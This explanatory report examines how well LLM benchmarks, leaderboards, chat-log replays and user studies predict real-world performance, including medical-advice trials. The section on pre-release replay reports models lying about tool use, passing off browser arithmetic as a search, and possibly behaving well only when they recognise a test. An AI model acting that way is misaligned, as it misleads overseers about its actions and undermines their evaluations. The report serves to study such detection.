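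The researchers searched benchmarks for six variants of each of 20 skills. The judge rated 87% of the retrieved items as relevant for writing a function in Python, but only 10% for the programming language Go. For stories, it rated 76% as relevant for fantasy and 52% for historical fiction. These are shares of the search results, so they don't show how many suitable items exist. But a plain keyword search found the same pattern, so the gaps probably come from the benchmarks rather than the search method. A high coding score is therefore weak evidence about how well a model writes Go.

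Models can rank differently even on items about the same subject. Some of the best models on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism came almost last on related items from HellaSwag, the text-continuation test. For "solving puzzles", the researchers compared an established test, which included a question about the order of coloured objects on a desk, with items their tool retrieved, which included a request for help from someone trying a first crossword. Both are reasonable tests of something, but a person choosing a model would need to know which one the score came from.

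### Turning logs into a benchmark

WildChat is the best-known public source of real requests. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published, and collected a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) drew a random sample of these conversations for *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* About 67% of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

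Raw logs are an inefficient way to compare strong models because they include requests, such as greetings, that almost any model can answer. WildBench, which Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, therefore keeps only 1,024 tasks from the WildChat project. The researchers first removed very short and very long requests, near-duplicates, toxic messages and non-English text. Language models then rated how much knowledge and reasoning each task needed. The researchers dropped the easy tasks, and people checked the rest.

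Language models also wrote a checklist of about five to ten questions for each task, such as whether a travel plan stays within the stated budget. An LLM judge uses the checklist to grade an answer from 1 to 10 or to compare it with another model's answer. Because judges tend to favour long answers, a slight win counts as a tie if the winning answer is much longer.

Choosing hard requests separates models better, but the score no longer estimates how often a model succeeds in ordinary use. Suppose 90% of requests are easy and 10% are hard. Model A handles 99% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, while model B handles 97% and 60%. B scores 10 points higher on a test of hard requests, but A succeeds slightly more often overall, at 94.1% compared with 93.3%.

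Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, raise two other objections to WildBench. More than 70% of its tasks have only one user message, and its checklists reflect a model's prediction of what the user wanted. The person who wrote the request never sees the new answer.

### Letting users vote

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, has users judge the answers to their own prompts. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2023. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them or for a tie. The site names the models only after the vote.

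The operators turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise results. If models A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), and ties are left out,

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

A program calculates the ratings that make the observed votes most probable. Only differences between ratings matter, because adding 100 points to every model's rating would not change the predictions.

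| Rating lead | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

When one model leads another by 50 points on a leaderboard, voters still prefer the lower-rated model 43% of the time. Small leads also take many votes to establish. With about 190 votes between two models, the margin of error is as large as the effect of a 50-point lead. Reducing it to the effect of a five-point lead takes more than 18,000 votes.

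### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, argued that Chatbot Arena's rules favoured large companies. Developers could test several unreleased versions privately and publish only the best result. The researchers counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

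Arena conversations matter because developers can train on them. In one experiment, adding them to a model's training data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

The operators replied that they had announced the private testing publicly and that any developer could use it. They argued that submitting more versions than competitors isn't unfair, and that finding the version people prefer is a legitimate use of the site. They also objected that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge and a fixed set of 500 prompts, so a gain there doesn't show how much a model would gain in human votes.

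Some of the benefit of private testing comes from luck. If a company tests 27 equally good versions with 3,000 votes each, every rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest will be about 13 points too high on average. New votes on the released version would remove this error. But if the versions differ in quality, choosing the best one brings a lasting gain that a company with a single entry can't get. The objection to the ArenaHard result is sound, but it doesn't show how much training on Arena data helps on the Arena itself.

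The version of a model on the leaderboard may also differ from the one people can use. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place. The version Meta had released for download later entered at about 32nd.

### Style, preference and correctness

Voters tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting. In 2024, the operators began to correct for this by adding style to the statistical model:

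log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + w × (style of A − style of B)

Style here means an answer's length and how many headings, lists and bold passages it contains. The program estimates a weight w for each of these features together with the models' strengths. Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

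The correction is useful, but it treats padding and helpful detail the same way. If a model writes longer answers because it explains more, the correction may remove credit that voters meant to give it.

A vote also measures preference rather than correctness. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar tax rule may not notice that the clearer of two answers is wrong. For a short story, though, preference is close to what the user cares about, and the University of Sydney researchers recommend the Arena's creative-writing category for this purpose. A model that leads in votes but trails on factual questions could therefore suit a novelist but not an accountant.

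### How requests change over time

Conversation logs go out of date. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured such changes in WildChat with a method they call LENS. They divided the English prompts into 12 periods, and separately by region and by type of user, such as early users who wrote often.

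A measure called MAUVE compares two groups of prompts. It represents each prompt as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, sorts similar prompts into clusters, and compares how much of each group falls into each cluster. A score near 1 means the two groups are very similar, and a score near 0 means they hardly overlap. Random samples from the whole dataset scored 0.96.

The researchers then trained three small open models on one group's prompts, with the original OpenAI models' answers as examples. They tested each model on another group's prompts and compared its answers with those of a matched model, which was trained on prompts from the same group as the test. For the comparison over time, the matched model's training data ran up to the test period, while the other model's data stopped earlier. GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The table shows the average results for the mismatched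 models.

| Difference between training and test prompts | MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The paper's abstract describes "large performance drops (73% average loss)". This figure is the average share of comparisons lost, not a 73% decline in the quality of the models' answers. The effect of time was modest. With ties excluded, the model with older training data lost about 54% of comparisons, which would be a gap of roughly 30 points on Chatbot Arena's scale. The gap tended to grow as the training data got older.

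The results for users and regions are much larger, but harder to interpret. Prompts differed less between types of user than between periods, yet the models lost twice as often, so the amount of change in the prompts can't fully explain the losses. Repetition may also contribute, because some heavy users sent the same template repeatedly, and a rival trained on their group could have seen near-copies of the test prompts. A test on new people from the same group would show how much this matters.

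The study also used small models trained on a narrow set of prompts, and a large general model may handle new kinds of request better. The change in the prompts is more relevant to benchmark designers. In a small sample that the researchers read, later prompts were longer and gave more detailed formatting instructions. For example, an early user asked for sentences with the word "impartial", while a later one set out rules for writing image descriptions.

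### Follow-up complaints as scoring criteria

People often reveal what they wanted only after they see an answer that lacks it. In July 2026, Li and colleagues used users' follow-up messages to build ExpectBench. They started with 4.8 million conversations from a larger release of WildChat and extracted specific expectations from these messages, such as a shorter answer or advice that fits the user's budget. They left out thanks, changes of topic and vague remarks.

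The dataset contains 12,000 requests in nine languages, half of them for testing, with an average of 2.9 expectations each. A model writes a new answer to the original request, and GPT-4o rates how well the answer meets each expectation, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). On a sample of 283 expectations, its ratings agreed well with those of human graders.

GPT-4o had the highest average score of the six models tested, at 2.72. The other five, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, scored between 2.00 and 2.69. The models did best on coherence and consistency, and worst on versatility, practical usefulness and following the user's constraints.

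Li and colleagues conclude that models often fail to satisfy their users. The scores probably exaggerate how often, because the test checks only for what the first answer lacked. If a user wanted five things and the first answer provided four, only the fifth becomes a criterion. The test is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how satisfied people are.

Some follow-ups may also express new wishes. A person who reads a story and then asks for a sadder ending may not have wanted one before. The researchers had models predict users' expectations from the first message alone, and even with ten guesses the best model covered only about 40% of them. They attribute this to the models' poor understanding of users, but some of these expectations may have been impossible to predict. Having people make the same guesses would help separate the two explanations.

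### Replaying conversations before a release

AI companies have far more recent logs than outside researchers do. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described "production evaluations", which use past ChatGPT conversations to look for problems in a new model. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues developed the method further in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and checked its forecasts against later use.

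The method starts with a random sample of conversations with the current model, from which a program removes identifying information. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and the new model writes the next reply. An automated audit looks for unfamiliar kinds of bad behaviour, while LLM judges count familiar ones, such as lying about the use of a tool. The share of replies with a given problem is the forecast for that problem after release. The researchers measure the size of a miss as

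error = the larger of (forecast / actual rate) and (actual rate / forecast)

A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies is off by a factor of 1.5 if the actual rate is either 15 or 6.7.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The median error of its forecasts was 1.5, and forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation mainly shows that the method can distinguish common problems from rare ones, which might also be possible using the previous model's rates.

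For GPT-5.4, the researchers therefore compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One assumed nothing would change from the previous model. The other used OpenAI's existing tests, which are made up of prompts that had caused trouble before and cover only some of the problems. The table shows how often the replay forecast was closer to the actual rate.

| Simpler method | All problems | Problems whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 |
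|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 11 of 20 | 8 of 11 |
| Existing difficult prompts | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 |

Overall, replay predicted problem rates no better than assuming they wouldn't change. It did better on the problems whose rates changed most, which matter most when deciding whether to release a model. But a company only learns which problems these are after the release, so it can't know beforehand which forecasts to trust. The researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the actual rates, but they used software they had updated after GPT-5.4 came out, so the test wasn't quite a forecast made in advance.

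The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release. A perfect replay would have reproduced the actual rates, but the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

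Replay has a clearer advantage in realism. When GPT-5.2 was asked whether conversations were tests, it said yes for 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. For six groups of conventional evaluations, the figure was 99% or more. Replay would therefore make it easier to catch a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

Coding agents are harder to replay, because a new model may edit files or contact other systems. The researchers had a second language model imitate tool responses, using the original session, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool use. A judge model asked to pick the real session from each pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI has since used this kind of simulation to assess GPT-6 Astra. On more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings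 as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

Outside researchers can replay conversations from WildChat instead. With 100,000 of them, the average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. That is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years old. But Sheahan and Carroll found that errors with WildChat were about 37 times as large for problems connected with tools and long tasks as for other problems.

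They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Anthropic researchers had assessed 11 of these models with Petri, a tool that generates difficult situations, and the two rankings of those 11 were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). The agreement is encouraging, but the judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured OpenAI's other models. Both methods may also mostly measure common faults, such as made-up facts, rather than the rare dangerous behaviour that Petri is meant to find.

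### What logs leave out

Rare failures may not appear in a sample. A failure has to occur in about 3 of every 100,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in the sample of 100,000 WildChat conversations. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. With a billion users, it could still happen many times a day, so companies also need tests that deliberately look for such failures.

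Logs also don't record why a conversation ended. A person who stops writing may have found the answer or given up. Tests like ExpectBench use evidence only from people who wrote back, so if people correct slightly wrong answers but leave after confusing ones, slight errors will look more common than confusing answers. An answer can also satisfy someone in the chat but fail when they try to use it.

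Some conversations are also missing for privacy reasons. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT left out people who didn't let the company use their data to improve models, as well as temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. The excluded conversations may differ from the rest, since people have reason to keep their most sensitive questions out of the records. WildChat's users knew their conversations would be published, which probably discouraged such questions even more.

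Recorded requests also depend on what models could do at the time. Few people ask for something they expect a chatbot to do badly, and the share of messages about images and other media rose after OpenAI released a better image generator. A test set drawn from older conversations would have contained too few of these requests. Logs also exclude people who have never used a chatbot. To find out how well a model would serve them, researchers have to recruit them, give them a task and check whether they complete it.

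## Members of the public using chatbots for medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom on whether a chatbot helps people decide what to do about their symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

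Each participant worked through one or two scenarios as if the symptoms were their own. The researchers randomly assigned them either to chat with GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Command R+ (a model from Cohere that searches the web), or to join a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Everyone then chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. The conditions a participant named counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

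The researchers also gave the full scenarios and questions directly to the models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The control group's 47% comes from The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8 | 55.5 |
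| People with one of these models | at most 34.5 | at most 44.2 |
| Control group | 47 | about 43 |

People who used a model were less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition. The four groups together were right about the level of care 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The control group did not differ significantly from any of the others on this measure. Participants who used GPT-4o were still more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, so their approval was a poor guide to how much the model had helped.

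In a summary for the public, Bean and colleagues write that people "are better off using online searches or their own judgment". The experiment supports this for naming conditions, but not for choosing a level of care, where using a model made no clear difference. It also can't show how well people would do using only their own judgment, because most of the control group looked things up.

### Two descriptions of the same headache

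In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, gives the messages that two participants sent to GPT-4o.

One participant described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light, but didn't mention that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended painkillers and rest in a dark, quiet room. A real patient who took that advice would have stayed at home with a life-threatening bleed. The other participant wrote that the "worst headache ever" had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room.

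Andrew Bean told the newspaper that "very small words make very big differences". But the missing word here conveyed an important fact, so the example shows the effect of missing information more than sensitivity to phrasing. Chance may also have played a part, since GPT-4o can give different answers to the same message. But the first message mentioned the stiff neck and light sensitivity that GPT-4o treated as warning signs in the other conversation, which was good reason for its reply to include a question about how the headache began.

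Another participant told Command R+ about severe stomach pains but left out where the pain was and how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, but the cause was gallstones. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message was incomplete. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later.

### From the conversation to the answer

Incomplete descriptions explain only part of the gap. When given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time on average. In conversations with participants, a relevant condition came up 69% of the time, but only about a third of participants' final answers included one. The rate therefore fell more between the conversation and the final answer (about 35 percentage points) than between the full scenario and the conversation (about 26).

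The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.3, and 39% of those were on the list. Participants were hardly better at choosing among the models' suggestions than if they had picked at random.

The metric may exaggerate this loss. It didn't penalize wrong conditions, so if participants had copied out every condition the model mentioned, they would have been right 69% of the time, well above the control group, without understanding their illness any better. A model answering alone could also raise its score by listing many conditions.

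Answers about the level of care can be compared more fairly, because each person or model gives exactly one. The models alone averaged 56% correct, and people who used them averaged about 43%. The difference between Llama 3 alone and people who used it wasn't statistically significant. Some of the errors therefore came from the models, which were not very good at judging urgency even when they had all the facts.

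### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests that are easier to run would have predicted their results. They took 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions, choosing ones that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people.

The researchers compared the exam score with the participants' results for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. The exam score was higher in all 30 cases for naming conditions and in 26 for choosing the level of care. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

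The exam scores also did little to predict which scenarios people would struggle with. This finding is less certain because some scenarios had very few matching questions, such as six for tinnitus and ten for bleeding around the brain. The experiment included only three models, so it can't show whether exam scores correctly rank models by how well they help users.

The researchers then replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o. These simulated patients chose the right level of care in 57% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 61%, much better than the human participants. They were also far too consistent, since in 26 of the 30 combinations either all ten chose the right level of care or none did.

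When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than another at choosing the level of care, real people did only about 2 to 3 points better. At naming conditions, the simulated patients' results were unrelated to people's. This is strong evidence against relying on this simulator. It was GPT-4o with instructions to use plain language and not to invent symptoms, but nothing in those instructions would make it forget a symptom or ignore good advice, as people did. A more realistic simulator might have predicted people's results better.

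### Older models, invented symptoms and paid participants

The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and the study was published about 16 months later. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by The Star said that the company had since retired the model in the study, and that current ChatGPT models were much better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, argues in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that the models already had the medical knowledge and that "the problem was interaction with people".

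Mahdi's argument is convincing for naming conditions, where a score of 95% leaves little room for better knowledge to help. But a newer model could help people more by asking better questions, explaining its suggestions more clearly or judging urgency more accurately. The Decoder adds that the experiment accessed the models through an API, without a chat product's system instructions, and included no reasoning models.

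The participants also weren't ill. Ethan Goh, a researcher at Stanford University, points out that people may talk differently about their own health. Someone in pain can say where it hurts without searching a page of text, and has more reason to take the answer seriously. But a sick person may be frightened, and won't have a written description of their symptoms. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

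Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, which may have encouraged some to rush. Rushing could have lowered scores in every group, but it is less likely to explain the control group's lead in naming conditions, because that group received the same payment.

New experiments could settle much of this without being very expensive. Payments to participants came to about £2,900 and data collection took less than eight weeks, although the doctors' work would add to the cost. With 600 answers per group, the margin of error for a group's score is about 4 points. Adding participants wouldn't make up for having only ten scenarios, since results could differ for other illnesses.

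Researchers seldom observe people in this way. The scoping review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* covers ten studies on symptom assessment and self-care, and their evidence is mainly people's own accounts of how they use chatbots and what they think of them.

### Newer models on written emergencies

Tests without patients are more common but have their own problems. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of OpenAI's health product, which launched in January 2026. Researchers gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. It recommended too low a level of care in 52% of its responses to emergencies. The prompt required the model to answer with a letter from A to D and didn't allow it to ask questions.

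*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six general models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the basic version of each case. It varied the wording and the answer format while keeping the medical facts the same. The table shows the results in percent. The emergency column covers the four cases behind the original 52%.

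| Prompt and answer | Acceptable level of care, all 60 cases | Too little care, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter | 82 | 17 |
| Patient's wording, free text | 79 | 50 |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84 | 21 |

The 17% isn't directly comparable with the original 52%, because the original test included all 16 variations. On the basic versions alone, ChatGPT Health had recommended too little care in one of the four cases.

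The models scored much worse on emergencies when they answered in free text, but every one of those failures was advice to see a doctor the same day, which is one level below going to an emergency department on the scale. In 60% of the free-text answers, the model also told the patient to seek more urgent care depending on something they had to check or report. This could work well in a conversation, but its safety depends on the patient doing the check, which a test without patients can't measure.

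Free text can also make a model look better. On a separate asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency option in 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when it answered in free text. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care every time in both formats. An evaluator who used only one format could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about which model is safer.

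### When the chatbot leads the interview

Bean and colleagues recommend that chatbots ask for the information they need, as doctors do. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13,917 people who described their real symptoms to a Google chatbot in the Fitbit app. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions, all built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four interviewed the user, asking either standard medical-history questions or questions the model chose.

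At the end, the chatbot listed possible conditions. If a participant also reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, the researchers checked whether the chatbot's top five included it. The four versions that interviewed the user were on average 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. The versions that asked standard questions included the diagnosis 78% of the time, and the versions that chose their own questions included it 72% of the time, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

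One of the interviewing versions gave a provisional diagnosis after every message. Laban and Hayashi's work on divided instructions suggests that such early answers can mislead a model, but this version still did better than the user-led version.

This is good evidence that asking questions helps a chatbot reach the right diagnosis. It doesn't show that the chatbot left people better off than a search engine would have, because no group used a search engine. The score also depends on the chatbot's list, not on what the person understood or did next, where Bean and colleagues found the larger loss. Only about 9% of participants reported a diagnosis, and people who see a doctor about their symptoms may differ from those who don't.

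Breda and colleagues also asked clinicians to read 517 of the conversations and list possible conditions. The chatbot's lists were more accurate. The clinicians had only the transcripts and couldn't ask questions, so the comparison measures how well each used the same information and doesn't show which would have done better with the patient.

In another randomised trial, participants did benefit from using a language model, but they were medical students. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports that students with a model gave the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a disease of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with a model were right and none of the others were.

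The 68 students were typically in their eighth semester. They probably knew better than most people which symptoms matter and could judge whether a suggestion made sense. The cases were also hard enough that the students had a lot to gain from help. So the trial is compatible with Bean and colleagues' results and suggests that how much a model helps depends partly on what its user already knows.

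### Benchmark questions answered by people with a model

The same is true outside medicine. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement into a task for people. Each participant answered some questions alone and others after chatting with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Participants earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct answer.

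The researchers also tested both models without people, using two answer formats. When the models could reply only with a letter, their scores differed from those of people using them by an average of 21 points. When the models could write freely and a program extracted the answer, the difference was 10 points. About half of the apparent gap between the benchmark and the users therefore came from the answer format.

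With free text, GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone. The lead shrank to 9 points when people used the models straight away, and to 5 when they first tried each question themselves.

Some of this narrowing is inevitable, because people already know some of the answers. If they answer 40% of the questions correctly regardless of what the model writes, and accept its answer on the rest, a 25-point lead shrinks to 15 points. People also caught some of the models' mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes. But their questions were sometimes vaguer than the benchmark's. In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone.

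The benchmark ranked these two models correctly, but it greatly overstated how much people would gain from using the better one. It also only weakly predicted how well people would do on individual questions. The correlation between the model's accuracy alone and the accuracy of people using it was about 0.45. It would have been about 0.9 if people using the model had been as likely to get each question right as the model alone.

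Chang and colleagues then trained a simulated user on part of their data, which raised the correlation between its results and those of real people by 0.22 to 0.26 on questions it hadn't seen. Experiments with people can therefore improve simulators, which might later replace some of those experiments.

### The same advice for different people

An exam question has the same right answer for everyone, but medical advice can be safe for one person and harmful for another. *Safe for Whom?*, a 2026 study by Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, gives the example of someone who asks how to get in shape for a big event. Advice to eat a little less and exercise several times a week suits a healthy 27-year-old runner but could harm a 17-year-old who has recently finished treatment for anorexia.

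The researchers collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and personal finance. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without any information about the user and once with a user profile written by professionals in healthcare or finance. When the judge had the profiles, the average rating fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for the most vulnerable users and rose slightly for the least vulnerable.

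Since the answers were identical, the change came from the information the judge had about the user. But the judge may give lower ratings to any advice for a person described as vulnerable, and the researchers didn't compare its ratings with those of human experts. Having the judge rate advice that professionals had written for the same vulnerable users could test for this.

Users could also tell the model about their circumstances. When the researchers added up to five personal facts to the question, the rating for the most vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without a profile. In a survey, people said they would mention nearly the same facts that professionals considered most important. They may mention fewer in practice, since Bean and colleagues' participants often left out important symptoms in actual conversations.

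### A system that asks for information

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has to find the missing facts itself. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* describes the system, which Microsoft researchers presented in *Science* in October 2026. MAI-DxO coordinates a simulated panel of medical experts, chooses what to ask about the patient's history and what to look for in the physical examination, then orders tests. After each result, it updates its list of possible diagnoses and decides whether to order more tests.

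Researchers tested Microsoft's diagnostic tool, MAI-DxO, on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It reached the right diagnosis in 83% of them, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report. General physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and the internet, and 22% without them. On a set of emergency room cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

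MAI-DxO was almost four times as accurate as physicians without references, but 2.3 times as accurate as physicians who had them. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), which first announced the system, gave only a figure close to the larger one, "more than four times higher". 박 also reports the technology site TechCrunch's objection that the physicians were generalists, while hospitals usually refer such difficult cases to specialists or teams.

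This format can show whether a system requests the information it is missing. A complete summary already includes details such as whether a headache started suddenly, so a model never has to request them. The researchers also estimated the cost of the tests so that a system couldn't look good simply by ordering all of them. MAI-DxO's diagnoses cost less than the physicians'.

MAI-DxO's questions are answered from a simulated case, whereas a real person may misunderstand a question or forget a symptom. MAI-DxO can also order blood tests and scans, which someone at home with a chatbot can't. The test ends with the diagnosis, so it can't show whether a patient would understand or act on it. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation didn't establish whether patients would fare better.

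Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston plan to test next how well the system rates how urgently patients in emergency waiting rooms need care. The test will involve real patients, but they will already have decided to go to hospital, so it won't show whether a chatbot can help people at home make that decision.
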